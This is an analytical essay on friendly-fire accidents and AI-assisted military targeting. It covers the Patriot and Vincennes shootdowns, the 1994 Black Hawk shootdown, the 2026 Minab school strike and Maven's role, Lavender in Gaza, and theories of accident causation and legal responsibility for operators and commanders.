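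Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*, still lists the three losses as friendly fire without giving a cause. The article is about another jet, a US F-16 whose pilot ejected on 4 December. According to a preliminary US assessment, the cause was "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft, though it is unclear whether anything hit the F-16. Abraham (2026), in *Iran war*, counts all four jets as apparent friendly-fire losses.

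If the reports about the Kuwaiti fighter are correct, its pilot made the same kind of mistake as a crew at a console and shot down three aircraft. A single misjudgement could explain all three losses, because a pilot who wrongly believes that a group of aircraft is hostile may fire at all of them.

The case is weak evidence for or against automation, because a fighter pilot also relies on radar, IFF and instructions from controllers, and any of these could have failed. Until investigators explain what the pilot saw and heard, the case shows only that a person who chooses the target can still misidentify it.

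### What carries over to newer AI

Neither Patriot in 2003 nor Aegis on the *Gettysburg* learned patterns from examples, as modern machine-learning systems do. Patriot's designers programmed its criteria directly, so the RAF board could examine them and see that they were too broad. Investigators might have to test a learned system on thousands of tracks to find the same weakness.

A learned system might also have done better by comparing the Tornado with earlier flights into Ali Al Salem and recognising a normal return to base. But if its developers had trained it mostly on missile attacks and too little on friendly aircraft with broken IFF, it could have repeated the older software's mistake for much the same reason.

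Other parts of the accidents had little to do with how the software recognised a target. *Machine Failing* similarly argues that military AI will still be software and will share many of the risks of older systems. Even with a more accurate classifier, the *Gettysburg*'s new watch would not have known that the IFF was broken. Once a false missile track had appeared in April 2003, the order to ready the launchers would have caused one to fire whether the computer used written or learned rules.

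## How do errors get through when software speeds up targeting?

The crews of the Patriot batteries and the *Gettysburg* had very little time to judge an incoming object. Officers who plan strikes on fixed buildings usually have hours, and sometimes years, but they also attack the wrong targets. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

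The people who chose the target worked at US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East, and at the intelligence agencies that supply it. These targeting staffs are well above the tactical unit that fires. Their errors matter to tactical teams because a ship's crew that launches a cruise missile at a building normally has to trust that somebody else has checked what the building is.

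### What Maven does and where people check it

"Maven" can refer to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that trained algorithms to find people, vehicles and other objects in drone video and satellite images. It can also refer to the Maven Smart System, built by the company Palantir, which combines such results with other data on one screen where staff can plan a strike. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that US forces in Iraq and Syria began using the algorithms in December 2017. Airwars reports elsewhere that CENTCOM first publicly linked the algorithms to particular strikes in February 2024, when it attacked more than 85 targets in those two countries.

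Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes staff using the planning system to click and drag their way through a strike plan in minutes, work that used to take hours or days. The system can suggest targets and compare ways of hitting them by the fuel and munitions needed. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents for it. Reports differ on how much the models did in Iran. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while Albergotti writes that such models are a long way from being able to make targeting decisions. Both could be true, since a model can suggest a target without deciding whether to hit it.

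People can catch a mistake at several points. Analysts first build an entry for a fixed target from images and other intelligence. CENTCOM keeps the list of these entries, and military lawyers examine it. CENTCOM can then ask for "target vetting", an optional check on whether the intelligence behind an entry is accurate. In the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, reviewers look over the targets again, and if something seems odd, they can have software compare old and new images of the site. A commander decides whether to attack. Afterwards, analysts assess the damage, and this may show what the missile actually hit.

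Maven's published accuracy figures have little to do with the Minab strike. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, first published in 2024, in which Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. These figures are old, and they measure how well the software identifies objects in images. In Minab, the staff needed to know what people were using the building for, not where it was, since it had stood in the same place for years.

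### How part of a naval base became a school

The New York Times (2026) reported in March that the Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood on the same block as buildings of the Revolutionary Guards' navy, on land that had once been part of the base. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound. By 2016 the school had its own entrance and a fence separated it from the base, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school was also easy to find online, since Reuters came across it in a scan of Iranian business listings.

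The US target database still described the site as military. In 2019, an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool had no link to the database the military uses to develop targets. People reviewed the building several times and nobody updated the entry, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late.

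In a July letter to the defence secretary, Senator Tim Kaine asked why the military had "ignored" the analyst's concerns. If the Los Angeles Times is right, the people choosing targets never saw them. In that case, the remedy is a better-connected database rather than correcting officers for disregarding a warning. Kaine also asked a more useful question, which was what formal procedures exist for analysts to report concerns about a target (Kaine, 2026).

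Old pictures do not fully explain the mistake either. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then the wall was up and the playground was painted. If those dates are right, anyone looking for a school could have seen one even in the old imagery. Albergotti calls the changes in the images subtle, whereas the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* says that the site "unmistakably presented as a school". Perhaps both descriptions are fair, because a new wall is easy to notice when comparing two pictures for changes but may be missed when only confirming that a known base is still standing.

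### The last days before the strike

The order for a very large attack came late in February, and the staff had to produce targets quickly. In the most detailed account of those days, CNN's sources said that Pentagon leaders kept pressing junior officers for targets, as 袁 (2026) reports for China's Xinhua news agency in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*. Analysts therefore updated the most urgent entries first, such as missile launchers and aircraft, which can move and posed the greatest threat to US forces. Many lower-priority entries, including the one for Minab, had not been updated when the war began.

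Both MIDB and MARS carried notices that the information on Iranian targets needed updating before use. Senior commanders went ahead anyway for "expediency", according to two sources quoted in Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. CENTCOM then worked out the strike's coordinates from outdated information that the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied, according to CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*.

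US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The missiles hit the school in the morning, when between 170 and 264 pupils were there, according to Just Security. It reports that three missiles hit the compound, while a United Nations fact-finding mission reports two.

The UN mission's report of 14 September also gives the latest independent death toll: 157 people, including 123 children, according to Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*. Minab's prosecutor had counted 156, including 120 pupils, and O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, used the same figures on 26 November. Many early reports gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 teachers, which came from Iranian state media.

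### Was it the analysts, the commanders or the software?

In March, Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, blamed the strike on the people who had built the target list over many years, and rejected early speculation that AI was at fault. They thought software might have prevented the error by comparing images or searching the internet. They said that the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, and that the base at Minab was neither unknown nor moving.

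In September, Bloomberg attributed a larger role to the software, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises its findings. Military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guards facility, and Maven included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. Some CENTCOM staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) reports that some staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but that it did not.

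Erfan's newsletter is openly partisan, and its headline overstates the findings it describes. The officials listed overreliance on AI as one of several failures, along with the loss of specialists in preventing civilian harm. CENTCOM had gone from ten of these specialists to one, and none of them reviewed the site.

| Account | What went wrong | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| Albergotti's sources, March | Analysts missed the change of use or did not record it | Played no part in the error, and might have caught it |
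| Cohen's sources, July | Commanders bypassed warnings that data were old | The databases displayed the warnings |
| Bloomberg's sources, September, as EconoTimes and Erfan report them | Old data, too few civilian-harm staff, too much trust in Maven | Maven recommended the site and did not flag the old data |
| Palantir's reply to Bloomberg | Palantir was not responsible for the data or for finding faults in the intelligence | There was no evidence that the software was to blame |

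The accounts of July and September differ on whether the computers gave a warning. Both may be true, because the warning may have been on the database while the staff who expected an alert were looking at Maven. The warning was also very general. A notice that the information on Iranian targets needs updating applies to a missile store as much as to a school, so a hurried reviewer can't use it to decide which entry to open first.

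The two accounts also describe different human errors. Staff who took the absence of a warning from Maven as a sign that the data were sound made an omission error. Commanders who knew about a warning and went ahead accepted a risk to save time, rather than trusting a machine too much. Training about automation bias might help the staff, but it would do little to change the commanders' decision.

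Palantir's defence is reasonable about the data, since the company did not write the entry for Minab, but weaker about how people use the product. Unless told otherwise, staff will assume that a system which collects everything on one screen has also compared it. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies that reviewers missed. This shows that such a check was technically possible within a few months, though it does not prove that the earlier version was defective.

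### What is established and what is not

An American missile hit the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, the CENTCOM commander, acknowledged in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with a U.S. missile. Satellite images show that the site changed from a base to a school, and the officials who have spoken to reporters agree that the military relied on outdated information.

Maven's part in the error is much less certain. The evidence comes from unnamed people describing a document that the public has not seen. They have not said how many staff expected an alert from Maven, or whether those staff would have checked the site themselves if they had not expected one. It is also unclear whether anyone ordered the optional vetting. One former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip that vetting on the first day of a campaign. The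 retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He is probably right, but a person can approve a recommendation without examining it, so his remark does little to clarify Maven's part.

The strike could have happened without Maven. The site was probably already on a list that the United States had compiled over decades, and a staff with paper files could have attacked it on the same bad information. But speed may still have mattered, because faster planning could raise the share of bad targets as well as their number. Analysts who can prepare only 100 targets will choose the most urgent, which are also the ones they have checked most recently, while a staff that can prepare 1,000 will also reach entries that nobody has opened for years. This is only an inference, though. The New York Times describes the Revolutionary Guards' navy as a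 top target of the campaign, so commanders might have included the base on a shorter list too.

CENTCOM received the inquiry's findings in April. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to hold them back until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The Pentagon had still not published them by 26 November, according to O'Connor.

The delay does practical as well as political harm. Cohen's sources said that CENTCOM had restricted the investigators' interviews to a handful of officers, although commanders still launching strikes on Iran could have learned from them. As of early July, nobody had ordered the last stage of the usual damage assessment, in which analysts review all the intelligence on a strike. A US official said the inquiry was meant to replace that stage. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest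 risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a person or a machine decides. By the end of the war's first month, the number of targets struck had reached 13,000.

### Fourteen minutes for each target

Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window in which to review targets. Nobody has published how many reviewers CENTCOM had or how long they spent, but an invented example gives a sense of scale. If 20 reviewers each work 12 hours on a list of 1,000 targets, they have 240 hours in total, or 14.4 minutes per target, with no time for meals or meetings. If two people have to check every target independently, each of them gets 7.2 minutes per target.

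Before they had the software, the same staff might have produced 100 targets a day, with 144 minutes to review each one. In the table, 1% of entries are wrong both with and without the software. Reviewers catch 80% of the wrong entries when they have 144 minutes for each target and 50% when they have a quarter of an hour.

| | 100 targets | 1,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Review time for each target | 144 minutes | 14.4 minutes |
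| Wrong entries on the list | 1 | 10 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 80% | 50% |
| Wrong entries that get through, on average | 0.2 | 5 |

The staff attacks ten times as many targets and lets 25 times as many wrong entries through. Even if the reviewers still caught 80% of the ten wrong entries, two would get through. To keep that number at 0.2, they would have to catch 98% of the errors in a tenth of the time.

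The example assumes that people review targets as they did before. Software could make each minute more productive by fetching the newest satellite image or checking a site against an online map. This is the best argument for using more AI in targeting, and some targeting experts made it after Minab. A short automatic check could also show reviewers where to spend their time. If they spent two minutes per entry checking when it was last updated, they would have 12,400 minutes left. That would allow about two hours for each old entry if there were 100, but less than 21 minutes if there were 600. A warning that covers most of the list saves very little time, unless commanders are willing to leave the old entries off the first day's list.

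Lack of time on the day does not by itself explain Minab. Fourteen minutes is long enough to look up a site on a map, and the mistake had been in the database for years. If the 20 reviewers in the example had started 30 days earlier, they would have had more than seven hours for each target. Staff can check fixed buildings long before a war, so a shortage of time on the first day may mean only that nobody checked them earlier.

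### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The best-known dispute about review time concerns Lavender, a program the Israeli military used in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some of the officers said that early in the war they had spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mostly to make sure the target was a man. They also said that the army had approved Lavender's use after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding the program about 90% accurate.

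The Israeli military disputed this description. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently to confirm that it met the legal definitions.

The two sides may partly be describing different things, since the military set out its rules and the officers described what they did. Officers with hundreds of names to get through can give only a quick look where the rules require an independent examination. Some names may also have gone through a longer check before they reached the officer who spent 20 seconds on them, although Abraham's sources did not describe it that way. Outsiders would need logs of the reviews to settle the matter.

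What the officers checked may matter more than how long they took. If Lavender wrongly marked 10% of 37,000 people, it made 3,700 errors. An officer who checks only that the target is a man will catch any women among those 3,700 but miss all the men. Doubling the time to 40 seconds would not help if the officer still checked only the target's sex.

The participants in Shereshevsky's experiments were wary of AI recommendations, but they had no queue of thousands of names and no superiors demanding more targets, so their wariness does not refute what the officers said.

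### Maven's early use in Somalia

Scandals are weak evidence of how software affects civilian harm on average. Shabibi tried to find out by looking at Somalia, where Maven arrived at an airbase used by US special forces in December 2017. The Pentagon had trained its algorithms on thousands of hours of drone video from the country. The man who led Maven's integration there called Somalia "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars, according to *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

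Shabibi found that civilian harm from US strikes increased after Maven's introduction, and found no evidence that the software had reduced it. The number of strikes that used Maven remains classified, so nobody outside the government can compare strikes planned with and without it. The analysis has to rely on timing, and other things changed at about the same time. In March 2017, President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, which could have increased civilian deaths whatever software the staff used. The Somali record is therefore good evidence against confident promises that AI targeting protects civilians, but it is weak evidence that Maven caused the harm.

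A case from Syria shows more clearly how the algorithms can contribute to a mistake. In 2019, while US special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, a man named Barakat was driving home from an olive press with two friends. Maven detected their vehicle, which the Americans watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Both friends died, and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim that they were civilians.

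Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and a more accurate detector would have found the same one. But the detection gave the commander no information about why three men were driving past at night, and in the middle of a raid it was easy to assume the worst.

### What reaches the crew that fires

The commander in Syria was leading a tactical team and received Maven's detection during the fight. The crew that launched the missiles at Minab was in a different position because a cruise missile flies to coordinates that somebody has supplied. The people who launch it may be hundreds of miles from the target and unable to see it. By the time they receive a target, several people seem to have confirmed it.

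That agreement can mislead, as it did on the *Vincennes*, if an analyst, a lawyer, a reviewer and a commander all relied on the same database entry. The lawyers could not object to the school as a target because their records listed it as a naval base. Military experts told Albergotti that it would have come off the list if it had been identified as a school.

Some of CENTCOM's staff apparently misread the lack of an alert from Maven much as the *Gettysburg*'s watch misread missing IFF replies. But CENTCOM's staff could have searched the internet or asked for a new satellite image, which an air-defence crew cannot do when a missile appears to be coming towards it. Some tactical teams, however, have better evidence than the staff above them. A drone crew watching a building can see children in the yard even if the database mislabels the building, and can prevent the strike if its orders allow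 it to refuse a target that headquarters has already approved.

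## How much of the fault lies with the operator?

A drone crew that could see children in a yard and fired anyway would clearly be at fault. Most crews that have shot down friendly aircraft had much less information, partly because of other people's decisions. How much blame they deserve depends on two questions that inquiries often confuse. The causal question is what changes would have prevented the accident. The moral and legal question is who should have acted differently, given what they knew and the time they had.

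### Accidents that nobody could foresee

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will sooner or later have a serious accident, however good its operators are. He called such events "normal accidents". A system is *complex* when its parts affect one another in ways its designers did not plan and its operators cannot easily see. It is *tightly coupled* when one failure triggers the next before anyone can intervene. A university is loosely coupled, because if a lecturer falls ill, the other classes carry on and there is time to find a substitute.

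Complexity grows faster than the number of parts. Ten components can interact in 45 pairs and 100 components in 4,950, not counting interactions among three or more. Testers cannot try every interaction in every condition.

Perrow's classic example is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes in detail. Two workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a valve that had opened to release pressure then jammed open, and water drained out. A backup supply did not work because someone had left its valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. Misleading instruments made the operators think there was too much water, so they switched off the remaining pumps. More than a third of the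 core melted.

Some of this was foreseeable. The filters that clogged had caused trouble for weeks, and the managers had chosen not to shut the plant down to fix them. An accident can therefore involve a surprising combination of ordinary failures, and fixing any one of them might prevent it.

Johnson applies Perrow's theory to military AI. He treats machine-learning algorithms as tightly coupled, since they react quickly and unpredictably and have many connections. Johnson also takes up Perrow's question of who should be in charge. A complex system needs decisions from people close to the trouble, who can see what is happening, but a tightly coupled one needs a quick, central response. Perrow doubted that giving more authority to people lower down would solve this problem, because they cannot foresee failures elsewhere in the system. That doubt is in tension with Johnson's view that junior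 leaders' initiative will matter more as AI spreads.

Johnson is also too quick to call the algorithms themselves tightly coupled. When a program labels radar tracks for an officer to read the next day, there is time to catch a mistake. If engineers connect the same program to a launcher in automatic mode, there is almost none. The coupling depends on what people attach to the algorithm, so engineers can loosen it without changing the algorithm.

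Perrow's theory fits the 2003 Patriot shootdown of a US Navy jet quite well, because a false track, an automatic mode and an order to get ready combined in a way nobody intended. It fits the Minab strike badly, because the staff had years to correct the entry for the school and the error was of a familiar kind.

### Organisations with few accidents

Other researchers asked why some organisations run dangerous equipment for years with so few accidents. They studied the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and its submarines, among others, and called them *high-reliability organisations*. They argued that these organisations study their failures closely and defer to whoever knows most about a problem, whatever that person's rank. In their account, these organisations also answer Perrow's puzzle about authority by shifting it as conditions change. Senior people keep control in normal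 conditions, but when something goes wrong, experienced operators can act alone and even bypass a procedure.

The two schools disagree less than their supporters tend to suggest, because better training and habits can greatly reduce the risk of an accident and still leave one quite likely over many deployments. If these improvements cut a ship's chance of a serious accident from 1% to 0.1% per deployment, the chance of at least one over 500 deployments falls from over 99% to about 39%.

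These lessons may not carry over to combat. *Machine Failing*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, notes that much of the research behind them looked at military operations outside combat, such as routine flying, where commanders could keep other goals from compromising safety. An air-defence crew cannot put safety first in the same way, because holding fire may also get people killed.

### The Black Hawks and the drift from procedure

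On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The weather was clear, and an AWACS, a radar aircraft carrying a team of controllers, was controlling both the F-15s and the helicopters. Almost no equipment had failed, but according to one Air Force official, the investigations identified more than 130 mistakes.

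Snook, a US Army officer who had been a victim of friendly fire, explained the accident by "practical drift", in which what people do slowly moves away from what the written procedures require. Leveson, Allen and Storey give an example in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*. One AWACS controller handled aircraft on their way to the no-fly zone and was supposed to hand them over to another when they entered it. But the Army's helicopters usually stayed close to the border and soon came back. Two handovers probably seemed a waste of effort, so the first controller kept the helicopters.

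This worked until 14 April, when the helicopters flew on towards Irbil, deep inside the zone. The pilots gave their destination by a code name that the controller did not recognise or look up, and the controller assumed they were still near the border. The controller responsible for the zone did not know they were there. A shortcut that is dangerous on one flight in 500 looks safe on the rest, so people who use it every day have little reason to go back to the rule.

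Other arrangements had also drifted. The rules required fighters to sweep the zone before anyone else entered, but the helicopters had an official exception that nobody had mentioned to the fighter pilots. The helicopter crews didn't know they should change their IFF code inside the zone, and they stayed on a different radio frequency from the fighters. The operation's commander thought every squadron received the helicopters' schedule, because he flew with an F-16 squadron that did. That squadron's leader had made a special effort to get it, which the F-15 squadron's leader had not done.

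The lead F-15 pilot queried the helicopters by IFF, got only a brief correct reply, and twice reported the contacts to the AWACS, where nobody warned that they might be friendly. Each F-15 then made one pass to look at them. The helicopters were Black Hawks with extra fuel tanks that the pilots' training pictures did not show, and the lead pilot mistook them for Russian-made Iraqi Hinds. The wingman radioed "tally two", meaning only that he saw two helicopters. The leader took this as agreement, and they fired.

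Researchers disagree about some of these causes. Snook attributes the missed handover to a broken computer terminal, which had separated two controllers who normally sat together. Leveson and colleagues reply that controllers did not hand over helicopters even when they sat side by side, so a working terminal might have made no difference.

Drift is also too generous an explanation of the pilots' actions. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, points out that they had to report any unidentified aircraft to a senior officer aboard the AWACS, who had the authority to stop them. They made no such report. About a week earlier, F-15 pilots had at first ignored that officer's order to break off another intercept, and their superiors had repeated the rule. Officials told GAO they saw no reason for the pilots' hurry. A slow, low-flying helicopter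 posed very little threat to an F-15, so the pilots could have made another pass or asked for advice. The Air Force's accident report did not discuss any of this.

### Faults that began with the software

*Machine Failing* looks for the causes of accidents in the design of equipment, long before an operator uses it. Ding argues that researchers have neglected how contractors design equipment and concentrated on what armed forces do with it after they receive it. He blames the "waterfall" method, which led to the Patriot's late testing. Under this method, officials write the requirements, a contractor builds to them, and users try the result near the end. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps, according to which 70% to 90% of safety-related decisions are made at the concept stage.

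He thinks this causes accidents in several ways. Users get confusing displays that they would have rejected early on. Nobody discovers how crews will really use the system, so some weaknesses stay hidden. When testing does expose a problem, the contractor or the armed force often leaves it alone because it has become too expensive to fix.

| Accident | What the crew did | What had happened during development |
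|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Reported that a climbing airliner was descending | An engineer asked for a display of how fast altitude was changing, but the system went to sea without it |
| Patriot, 2003 | Trusted a label that marked a jet as a missile | Tests had revealed this kind of error, but nobody corrected it or taught crews about it |
| *John S. McCain*, 2017 | Lost track of which station was steering the ship | Designers replaced mechanical controls with touch screens without consulting the Navy's human-factors experts |

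The engineer in the *Vincennes* case, Matt Jaffe, had served on ships with similar systems in the Vietnam War. Without the display he wanted, an operator had to compare two altitude readings and work out the trend during a fight. Jaffe recalls that the Navy discussed his team's written requirements in a single meeting of a few hours. The official report on the shootdown refers to the captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA, the company that developed the system.

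The *McCain*, a US destroyer, is Ding's clearest case. The ship turned suddenly into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The captain had put the navigation system into a backup mode that removed some of its safeguards, partly because he did not understand its automated functions. Crews had been disabling the touch screen to avoid turning the rudder by accident. When the Navy finally surveyed its crews, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. The case also shows that letting experienced people bypass procedures, which the high-reliability school recommends, can make an accident more likely if the system leaves them with a poor understanding of the risks.

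For contrast, Ding describes the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, when the US Air Force scheduled flights with software from its own team, Kessel Run. The team had built the software in short cycles with constant advice from users. When the number of flights overloaded it, the team fixed it within 12 hours.

These cases show that development can contribute to accidents, but not how often. Ding chose three systems that had accidents, but many other systems that the Pentagon bought by the same method had none. Kabul was one operation, and a software failure there would not have fired a missile. The *Vincennes* evidence is also weaker than it looks because, although Jaffe's display would probably have exposed the false report of a descent, Admiral Crowe doubted that this report settled the captain's decision.

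The people who fit a system into an existing organisation can also be at fault, along with its operators and developers. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) observe in *Integrators at War* that people tend to overlook these "integrators" and blame either "design faults" or "user error". They write about AI advice on whether to go to war, but their point also applies to Minab, where nobody had connected the tool that held an analyst's note to the database of targets. Each program may still have worked as its makers intended.

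None of these theories can determine what percentage of an accident the operator caused. An accident might happen only because a jet's IFF failed, a commander planned a bad route and a crew fired. Removing any one of these would have prevented the accident, so each is fully a cause. To divide the blame, investigators have to consider what each person could reasonably have done.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

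Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the blame often goes to the wrong person, someone who had little control over the system. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and its makers, at the expense of the human.

Her main example besides Three Mile Island is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up, which caused a stall, meaning that the wings no longer produced enough lift. The nose eventually rose so far that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning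 came back. Neither pilot could feel the other's inputs through the control stick. The aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the sensors froze.

American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion and gave less space to the fact that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish finds a similar bias in the rules. Regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can be found at fault.

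Elish does not claim that the operators did nothing wrong, or that operators always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the public blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known that anything was wrong, and investigators had worked on the cases for months before the press reported them. An operator is more likely to take the blame when the accident is sudden and public, and when something on the screen looks obvious afterwards, both of which are usually true of friendly fire.

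After the *McCain* collision, the Navy dismissed the ship's top officers but held nobody responsible for the software. That looks like a moral crumple zone, although a captain has far more control over a ship than a passenger has over a car. The captain of the *Gettysburg* could have asked about the faulty IFF hours before he fired. The Patriot officer is a better example of a moral crumple zone, because the order to ready the launchers was a sensible precaution, but it caused the equipment to fire a missile.

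In the Black Hawk case, by contrast, no one was convicted. 130 mistakes contributed to the disaster, so each person involved could point to mistakes made by others. Military authorities investigated 14 officers. One received a non-judicial punishment, nine received letters of reprimand, admonition or counselling, and three faced no action. The other, the senior director on the AWACS, went before a court-martial. He argued that his radar screen had not marked the helicopters as friendly, and the court acquitted him.

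### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some philosophers, including Robert Sparrow, worry that autonomous weapons could leave nobody to blame for wrongful deaths. The programmers could not predict what the weapon would do in a particular battle, and may have warned that it would sometimes make mistakes. The commander sent it out but did not choose the target. The weapon did, but it makes no sense to punish a machine. If each of these points is right, nobody is responsible for the deaths, which is the supposed *responsibility gap*.

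The usual reply is that the commander remains answerable for deciding to use the weapon in that place and under those conditions. People do not need to foresee a particular death to be responsible for it. Suppose that a system wrongly attacks one in every 10,000 friendly aircraft it encounters, and a commander switches it on for a campaign in which it will encounter 30,000. The commander cannot know in advance which aircraft it will attack, but should expect about three wrongful attacks, and the chance of at least one is 95%.

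This reply is strongest when the commander knows the error rate. Someone who has tested a system only in the desert cannot say how often it will fail in a crowded port or after the enemy changes tactics. Even then, the commander knows the rate is unknown and chooses to take the risk. The reply is much weaker if the developer hid test results or a superior ordered the commander to use the system. In those cases responsibility moves to the developer or the superior, so there is still no gap in responsibility.

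In practice, courts may be unable to convict the people responsible, because a criminal conviction usually depends on what one person knew and intended, and the knowledge behind these accidents is spread among many people.

### The duty to check, and Minab

Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is not civilian. The United States has not joined the protocol, but lawyers widely regard this rule as binding on every country by custom. What is feasible depends on the time, resources and conditions. An attacker who doubts whether a place such as a school has a military use must presume that it does not.

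Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis based on the early findings about Minab, concludes that this standard is hard to reconcile with what happened. The target was a fixed building, the data were years old, and commercial satellite images showed the change. The danger of using old data was already familiar from 1999, when the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because it had relied on an outdated map.

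The United States holds that an attack is lawful if the attacker reasonably and in good faith believed that the target was military. Nobody has shown that the staff doubted that the school was a military target, so the dispute is over whether their belief was reasonable. A sincere belief is not enough if they could easily have checked it. Just Security treats the failure to verify the target as a violation in its own right, apart from the missile strike on the school.

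The duty also continues during an attack. After the first missile, the principal reportedly moved pupils to a prayer room, and the second missile hit that room. If the staff had programmed all the missiles in advance, they had no chance to reassess, but anyone who saw the result of the first strike and let the next one go ahead would be much more at fault.

A violation is not automatically a war crime. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, prosecutors would have to show that someone intended to attack a civilian building. Commanders can be liable for their subordinates' crimes, but only if they knew about them or consciously disregarded clear information. Just Security therefore considers a war-crimes conviction unlikely and thinks the American military offence of dereliction of duty fits better. That offence requires only that a person had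 a duty, knew or should have known about it, and neglected it, but it applies only to uniformed personnel, not to civilian analysts or contractors.

Later reports make the commanders' position harder to defend. If senior officers did bypass the notices about old data, they knew that some entries might be wrong. That is strong evidence that they failed to take precautions, but weaker evidence of a war crime, because they could not have learned from such a general notice that this building was a school. In September, the UN's fact-finders went further and accused the United States of war crimes.

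The crew that launched the missiles had the least opportunity to check and is probably the least to blame. The duty to take feasible precautions falls most heavily on the people with the most time. This is roughly the reverse of a moral crumple zone, in which an operator is blamed for a failure they had little control over.

### The commander's dilemma

Precautions cannot remove every hard choice. A commander may have some reason to doubt a machine's warning but no time to find out more, and either following the warning or overriding it can end in disaster.

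| | The contact is an attacker | The contact is friendly |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a "hostile" label and fires | The crew survives | The commander killed friends because a machine was wrong |
| Overrides the label and holds fire | The commander ignored a correct warning | Everyone survives, and there may never be an inquiry |

Suppose the system's "hostile" labels are right 95% of the time, which gives odds of 19 to 1 that the contact is hostile. The commander then hears a garbled radio call that is ten times as likely if the contact is friendly as if it is hostile. The odds fall to 1.9 to 1, or a 66% chance that the contact is hostile. Under the firing rule derived earlier, a commander who thinks killing a friend is as bad as sparing an attacker should fire, while one who thinks it is three times as bad should hold fire.

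If 100 commanders faced this evidence and all fired, about 34 would hit a friend. If all held fire, about 66 would let an attacker through. Investigators would see only the cases that ended badly. After a friendly-fire death, the radio call would look like a warning that the commander ignored, and after a successful attack, the label would look like one, even though the evidence and the quality of the decision were the same in both cases.

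The way institutions assign blame can also change what commanders do and make the human check less useful. An officer who followed the system can say that anyone would have done the same, while one who overrode it has to defend a personal judgement. If inquiries punish failed overrides more harshly, officers will learn to follow the system even when they have good reason to doubt it. If inquiries instead punish the officers who trusted it, officers may reject good advice to protect themselves.

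### A fair standard for a decision made in seconds

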